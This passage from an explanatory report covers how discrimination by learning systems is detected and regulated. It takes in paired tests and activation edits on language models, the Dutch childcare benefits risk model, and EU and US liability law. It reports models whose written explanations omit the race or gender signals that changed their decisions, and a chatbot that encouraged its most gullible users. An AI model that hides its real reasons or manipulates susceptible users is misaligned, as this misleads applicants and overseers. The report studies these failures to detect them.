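4. The software drops characteristics that look unlikely to matter, tests the others on more applications, and checks whether the model mentioned them as reasons.

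The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, looking for biases that a model mentioned in at most 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed. In hiring, the hidden gender biases favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, and the hidden racial biases favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans by 2.7 to 5.1 points. Each kind appeared in five of the seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often. The software also found biases that nobody had suggested, such as one model's preference for applicants who spoke Spanish.

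About a third of the biases had confidence intervals that included zero, so those biases need another test. Some of the generated applications were implausible. A preference for Spanish may be reasonable for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, so a person still has to judge each finding.

Operators should run such pairs on every version they release, with the same instructions, tools and stored history that accompany real users' requests. The BBQ benchmark missed the preferences that language models developed during the hiring game, and a test in an empty conversation would have missed them too.

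Operators also can't rely on a model's stated opinions to detect discrimination. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) asked six models directly about differences between social groups, and also had them write fictional people from those groups and make decisions as those people. The decisions differed by group in nearly all the simulations. More advanced models showed less bias in their direct answers but more in the decisions. The study measured how models portray people, not how they treat applicants, but it is another case in which direct questions gave false reassurance.

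Changing only the name on an application does not reveal discrimination through proxies. If a model disadvantages applicants from a certain postcode, it will make the same decision whatever the name and pass the test. The operator also has to vary the postcode, school or dialect, which requires some idea of which variables act as proxies.

### Looking inside the model

Paired tests can also miss bias if the prompts are too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs and instructed them not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias when the prompt was short and simple. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. The gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants.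 GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction when they answered only yes or no.

The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. That test used an older Claude model in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Wherever bias appeared, across all models and settings, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, by up to 12 points. An employer could not ignore this, because the law protects white and male applicants too. The bias persisted after Karvonen and Marks removed the company's statements about diversity, so those statements did not cause it.

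Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for any mention of race or gender as a factor and found none, even for the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the group signal changed. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) also found that models give less attention to subtle biases than to explicit ones in their written reasoning.

The reasoning may still contain indirect clues to bias. *BiasTrace* (2026) labelled reasoning behaviours and found that some neutral-looking ones, especially overthinking, helped predict biased answers. It is not yet known whether these patterns hold across models and languages. An operator could use them to choose cases for a paired test, but their absence does not prove that an answer is fair.

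A more direct approach is to examine the numbers inside the model, called activations, while it reads an application. Karvonen and Marks found a direction u that represents race by comparing average activations for texts about Black and white people, much as Fein and colleagues did for answer length in reward models. They then replaced each activation v with

v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant then has the same neutral value along this direction. They did the same for gender.

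Across the open models and prompts, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It worked even when the only sign of race was membership in a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of invented texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

Karvonen and Marks designed this edit as a repair, but operators can also use it as a test by running each application with and without it. If the racial gap closes, the model was probably using its internal representation of race, even if its explanation cited only experience and skills. Karvonen and Marks used the same reasoning to argue that the colleges affected decisions through race and not just prestige.

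The method requires access to the model's weights, so an employer that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the developer to run it. It also detects bias only on the characteristics that someone tests. Karvonen and Marks tested two racial groups and two genders, but not age or disability. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the reported gap sizes are out of date, but the procedures can be run on any newer model.

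### Matching the methods to the four routes

Each route from clean-looking data to discrimination leaves different evidence:

| Route | Methods most likely to detect it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies and biased labels in the data | Selection rates by group; pairs that vary the proxy; internal inspection | Pairs that vary only the name; accuracy measured against the biased label |
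| Bias in the reward | Pairs run on successive versions; selection rates by group | User ratings and other measures that share the reward's bias |
| Gaps created by the system's own choices | A randomised share with recorded probabilities | Success rates among the people selected; pairs without the system's history |
| A harmful strategy that pays | Pairs that differ in the type of user; hands-on testing; complaints | Averages over all users; standard benchmarks |

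Operators can use selection rates to detect that a system's own choices have excluded a group, but they can find out whether that group would have done well only by making a share of selections at random.

Harmful strategies are the hardest to detect, because most of these methods require somebody to name the group or behaviour in advance. For example, an operator would have had to suspect that gullibility mattered before catching the chatbot that encouraged only its most susceptible users. Software that generates its own hypotheses, such as Arcuschin and colleagues', can widen the search. Hands-on testers can also notice things that nobody thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's did before the April launch.

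## How outsiders uncover these failures and what the law requires

A rejected applicant usually has only one letter to go on, while the operator can compare thousands of decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people can hardly tell from an opaque decision whether their origin played a part in it. To find a pattern, outsiders have to combine many people's experiences, test the system themselves, or obtain its records.

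### What outsiders can prove

Complaints are often the first sign. If fifty people with foreign names report that the same agency stopped their benefits, somebody should investigate. But investigators can't calculate a rate from complaints alone, because fifty complaints could come from 200 affected people or 20,000, and people with local names may have had the same trouble without reporting it. Complaints also miss people who don't know they were excluded, such as those who were never shown a job vacancy.

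Test accounts and test searches allow a fair comparison because the tester decides what differs. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a 2013 finding that Google searches for names that sounded African American were more likely than searches for white-sounding names to bring up advertisements suggesting that the person had an arrest record. Google's system presumably favoured the advertisements that got the most clicks and so picked up its users' racial bias, but only Google had the records to confirm that.

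A test also measures only the difference that the tester builds into it. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* discusses a study in which current and former Uber employees found that women drivers earned 7 per cent less per hour than men. They used the company's trip records to trace the gap to where people drove, how experienced they were and how fast they drove. An outsider who varied only the driver's name could have learned whether passengers cancelled on women, but would have missed all three causes. But the insiders did not consider whether passenger harassment was one reason women left the platform far more often than men.

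In Europe, people can also ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. One file proves little, but a union or campaign can pool hundreds. Uber and Ola drivers went to court over such requests, and in 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered the companies to disclose more about their automated decisions. Pooled files are good evidence of how a system treated the people who contributed them, but volunteers are not a random sample, so their files can't establish how often the same thing happens to everyone else. A file may also leave out why the system selected somebody.

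Journalists sometimes obtain the system itself. After public records requests and months of negotiation, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports got the model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients. With a copy, journalists can change one input at a time and see how the score changes. This is strong evidence of how that version scores people, but it does not show what caseworkers did with the scores. It also does not show how a model that keeps learning scored people a year earlier, unless somebody saved the earlier versions.

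Courts can force a company to hand over internal emails, test results and training records, which can show what it knew and when. But the claimant usually needs some evidence before a court will order this. The judge may keep the documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before the public sees them.

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm from the press and other sources. They can show that similar faults have occurred in several places, but not how common a fault is, because they contain only what somebody noticed and reported. If a hiring system stopped choosing one group and nobody noticed, the failure would probably never appear in them.

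### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax administration's benefits office pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96 per cent for families on low incomes. From April 2013 to November 2019, it used a "risk classification model" to decide which claims its staff would check by hand. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how it worked:

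1. Each month, the model read all the draft decisions on new and changed claims.
2. It compared them with past examples of correct and incorrect claims, using indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare.
3. It gave each claim a risk score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2.
4. Staff checked the claims with the highest scores, as many as they had time for. They did not know the scores or the reasons for them.

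New claimants selected for a check could wait months for their first payment. The ministry says existing claimants kept their old amount and waited only for the increase they had requested, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that selection immediately suspended a family's benefits.

One of the model's indicators recorded whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen, and "no" raised the score. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch. Staff had included the indicator because a gang had recently used Bulgarian citizens to defraud the benefits system, and because they had found more errors in claims from people without Dutch nationality. The people who built the model knew about this discriminatory variable but the public did not, so the case differs from one in which nobody noticed a proxy.

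### Whether the model reinforced its own decisions

The model learned partly from its own selections. Its first training examples were mostly claims that staff had checked by hand. The office later added claims that the model had picked for checking, along with some chosen at random. Each new set of examples changed the weights of the indicators.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls the result a "discriminatory loop". But according to the ministry, the nationality indicator's weight in the childcare model fell over the years as the model received more examples of correct claims from foreigners. By October 2018 the indicator no longer helped to predict errors, and the office removed it.

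One reason may be that the model compared correct claims with incorrect ones, whereas the police urn model only counts discovered crimes. If staff check 1,000 foreign claimants and 100 Dutch ones, and 10 per cent of each group made an error, a count gives 100 errors against 10, even though the error rates are the same. The random checks also gave the model examples that it would not have selected.

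The checks could still have created a feedback loop. The ministry admits that staff wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send in documents or the office failed to record them properly. Suppose that 5 per cent of claims from both Dutch and foreign parents contain real errors, but staff also wrongly reject 4 per cent of the correct Dutch claims and 14 per cent of the correct foreign ones, because foreigners have more trouble with the paperwork. The records will then show errors in about 9 per cent of Dutch claims and 18 per cent of foreign ones, and a model trained on them would rate foreigners as about twice as risky. Adding randomly selected claims would not correct this, because they go through the same faulty checks. The ministry says only that it cannot rule out some bias in how the model worked and how staff used it.

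The best figures on who was affected come from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which later ruled against Meta over job advertisements. College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a summary of its investigation, uses data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. The table shows how many times as often each measure affected people of foreign origin as people of Dutch origin:

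| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection by a rule for large benefits | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigation by the anti-fraud programme CAF | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| Checks before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The nationality indicator probably does not explain the whole gap in the first row, because many people of foreign origin are Dutch citizens, and the indicator did not distinguish them from other citizens. Other indicators could act as proxies for origin. The office found that a disproportionate number of the 1,000 highest-scoring claims came from single parents, people in cities and families with incomes below €20,000. The ministry attributes this partly to poor families receiving the largest benefits. The institute's ratios do not separate the effect of origin from that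 of income.

The gap also narrowed between 2014 and 2018, whereas a runaway feedback loop would have widened it. Data from two years are not enough to show whether the model became steadily more discriminatory by learning from itself, but they don't support that idea.

### What officials decided

The largest gap in the table came from CAF, where investigators pursued suspected organised fraud. Officials also searched their databases by nationality, and they, rather than a learning system, chose to investigate every claimant with Ghanaian nationality. According to Amnesty International, they investigated 6,047 people after a fraud alert about 120 to 150.

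Human policy also determined how much a family could lose after a check. A missing signature or a late payment to the childcare provider was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes. Amnesty International reports that parents labelled as fraudsters were automatically also labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence" if they had to repay more than €3,000, and then lost the right to repay in instalments.

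The tax administration also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to pay for itself. This gave officials a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not an accusation was true. The officials were responding to a badly chosen reward, which can also corrupt a learning system.

The office therefore used a discriminatory model to help decide whom to examine. Most of the damage that followed came from rules that people wrote and applied. A perfectly fair model would have spread that damage more evenly but not reduced it much.

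### Seven years until an official finding

According to the finance ministry, the deputy ombudsman asked about the nationality indicator in 2013, the model's first year, and concluded after hearing the office's explanation that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects. The office kept the indicator for another five years.

In April 2017, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip that the benefits office was recording second nationalities and checking foreigners more often. According to its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the tax administration wrote in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, but almost two years later the director of the benefits office admitted that this statement had been incorrect or incomplete.

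Others looked into how the families were treated without knowing how the model worked. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's harsh treatment of 232 families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, warned that it was acting unlawfully. The news organisations RTL Nieuws and Trouw made the affair widely known in September 2018. In July 2020, more than seven years after the model was first used, the data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

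Ordinary appeals had not revealed this. The institute explains that judges mainly examined the written reasons for reclaiming money and did not look at how the office had picked the family for a check. Some parents saw their own files, which often showed that checks had begun but not why. Uncovering the problem took an authority with the power to enter the building, demand documents and question staff.

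Even with that authority, the investigators could not obtain some of the evidence. The office had kept no record of how it trained the model before March 2016, so they could not confirm from documents that the nationality indicator dated from 2013. An employee had also deleted the results of database searches by nationality, citing privacy rules.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the families had suffered unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. It promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. The data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million. The ministry did not publish its explanation of how the model learned until November 2021, when it released it with more than seventy internal documents. By then, people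 had made 19 public records requests about the affair in five years.

When the office began work on a successor model, it decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect claims. The new model had fixed indicators, and staff could see why it had selected a claim and tell the claimant. In May 2026, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

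### The European Union's rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The high-risk category includes systems for recruitment, targeted job advertisements, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so it would probably include a system like the Dutch model.

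The Act's wording is unclear about models that are retrained in rounds. A company that trains each year's hiring model on the previous version's selections creates a feedback loop, but it could argue that no version continued to learn after release. The Act also lets a learning system change without a new conformity assessment (the formal check before release) if the provider specified those changes in advance.

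Article 72 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. According to a summary by the parliamentary database IPEX, the European Commission's proposal to simplify the Act would drop the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan, which would give providers more freedom in how they monitor.

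Under Article 73, a provider must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and normally within 15 days of learning of it. A provider that never compares results by group may not detect discrimination it would have to report, so the monitoring duty is more important than the reporting duty.

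Comparing results by race requires data that European privacy law specially protects. A new Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). The rule matters for race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but providers have always been able to test more easily for sex and age bias because those data are not specially protected.

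Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July and set fixed start dates, instead of tying the start to the readiness of technical standards as the Commission had suggested. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) lists the dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Until then, people who suspect a learning system of discrimination must rely mainly on equality and data protection law, which were also the basis of the Dutch findings.

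### The United States after the federal retreat

American law forbade employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact long before employers used AI for hiring. The government now largely declines to enforce that prohibition. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then gave its staff until the end of September to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

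An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main law on employment discrimination by race and sex, in 1991, so workers can still sue over it after filing a complaint with the commission. The Supreme Court accepted similar claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Title VI covers schools, hospitals and others that receive federal money, but the Court decided in 2001 that private people cannot sue over disparate impact under that statute, so no one is left to enforce that rule now that the government has withdrawn.

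*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading private case about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. Workday argued that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly took part in deciding whom to reject.

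In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. The judge decided only that these applicants had enough in common to proceed together, not that the software discriminates. The ruling matters to outsiders because a court can order Workday to produce records that might show how the software treats older people, which no single applicant could measure.

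Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike existing employees, cannot sue for disparate impact under the federal age discrimination law. An applicant's chances of winning such a claim may therefore depend on where the case is heard.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Under these rules, whether an employer tested for bias is also relevant in court. The Dutch investigators could have answered more of their questions if they had had four years of records. The state laws face political pressure because a presidential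 order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### Who has to prove what

European and American law both make the operator justify a disparity, but they ask different things of the claimant first:

| Law | What the claimant must show | What the operator must then show |
|---|---|---|
| EU equality law | Facts that suggest discrimination, such as a considerable or persistent statistical gap | That no discrimination occurred, or that a legitimate aim made the practice suitable and necessary |
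| US law on race and sex in employment | A particular practice that causes a disparity | That the practice is job-related and necessary for the business |
| US law on age in employment | A particular practice that causes a disparity | That the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age |

In American race and sex discrimination cases, the claimant can still win after the employer's defence by proving that the employer refused to adopt an available, less discriminatory alternative. Title VII also makes an exception that suits neural networks. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the claimant may challenge the process as a whole without identifying the variable that caused the harm.

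In Europe, opacity can count against the operator. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system is completely opaque and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system is fair. The case concerned ordinary pay supplements, but the reasoning applies well to a model that nobody can explain. In 2012 the court ruled that rejected applicants have no general right to see the successful candidate's file, though an employer's refusal to disclose anything may help to establish a presumption of discrimination.

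According to College voor de Rechten van de Mens, complainants need not prove that discrimination is the only or even the most likely explanation. After the College investigated the Dutch tax office, the office had to disprove discrimination in each individual complaint, which Nextens, a tax publisher, says the government had hoped to avoid. But parents gained this advantage only because a public body had obtained data on every claimant. Outside tests of Meta's job advertisements also led to a presumption of discrimination, even though the testers had no access to Meta's records.

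American claimants start with a heavier burden than European ones, but they have stronger tools for forcing disclosure once a case is under way. A claimant with a good outside test may therefore be better off in Europe, and one whose only evidence is inside the company may be better off in the United States.

### Responsibility for a pattern that nobody intended

One argument for holding operators responsible for discrimination that nobody intended or could see in the training data is that they are better placed to do something about it. The operator chose the reward, profits from the system and can compare its decisions across groups, while the people it turns away can do none of these things. If the law punished only known discrimination, an operator would be safest not checking for it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that a company can hide deliberate discrimination behind a complicated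 proxy. A rule based on effects covers such cases without requiring proof of motive.

Amnesty International wants to go further and ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions that have legal effects or a major impact on people. Such a ban would have stopped the Dutch risk model, but it would not have stopped officials from searching for Ghanaians.

The American government makes the main argument against liability for effects. It says that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will balance their selections by race, which is itself disparate treatment. Another objection is that an organisation may not know that its system discriminates. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that organisations often deploy systems for which somebody else has made many of the important choices, and that the effects may become visible only in use. A small employer that rents hiring software may have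 too few applicants to detect a bias. Liability could also drive organisations from algorithms to human judgement, which may be no fairer. In 2014 the Dutch anti-fraud investigators had a larger disparity than the model, although the comparison is rough because the two had different tasks.

These objections are strongest against heavy damages for a harm that nobody could have foreseen, and weaker against a duty to measure results after release and correct the problems found. After a system has made 100,000 decisions, its operator could have tallied the results, so clean training data is a poor excuse for missing a pattern in them. American employment law already separates correction from heavy damages to some extent. A worker who proves disparate impact under Title VII can obtain back pay and a change in the practice, but compensation for distress and punitive damages require intentional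 discrimination. When the employer is small, it would make more sense to place the duty to measure on the software's supplier, which can combine results from many customers.

Europe's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, require courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. The rules provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for an unfair rejection alone, so they do not help most victims of discrimination.

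Equality law on both continents does not cover some patterns. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that Dutch insurers charged drivers more if their apartment number contained a letter, such as 4A or 20C. A learning system could find thousands of groups like this. Unless the letter correlated with a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, the insurer would usually not have to justify the surcharge, even if it seemed arbitrary to the drivers who paid it.
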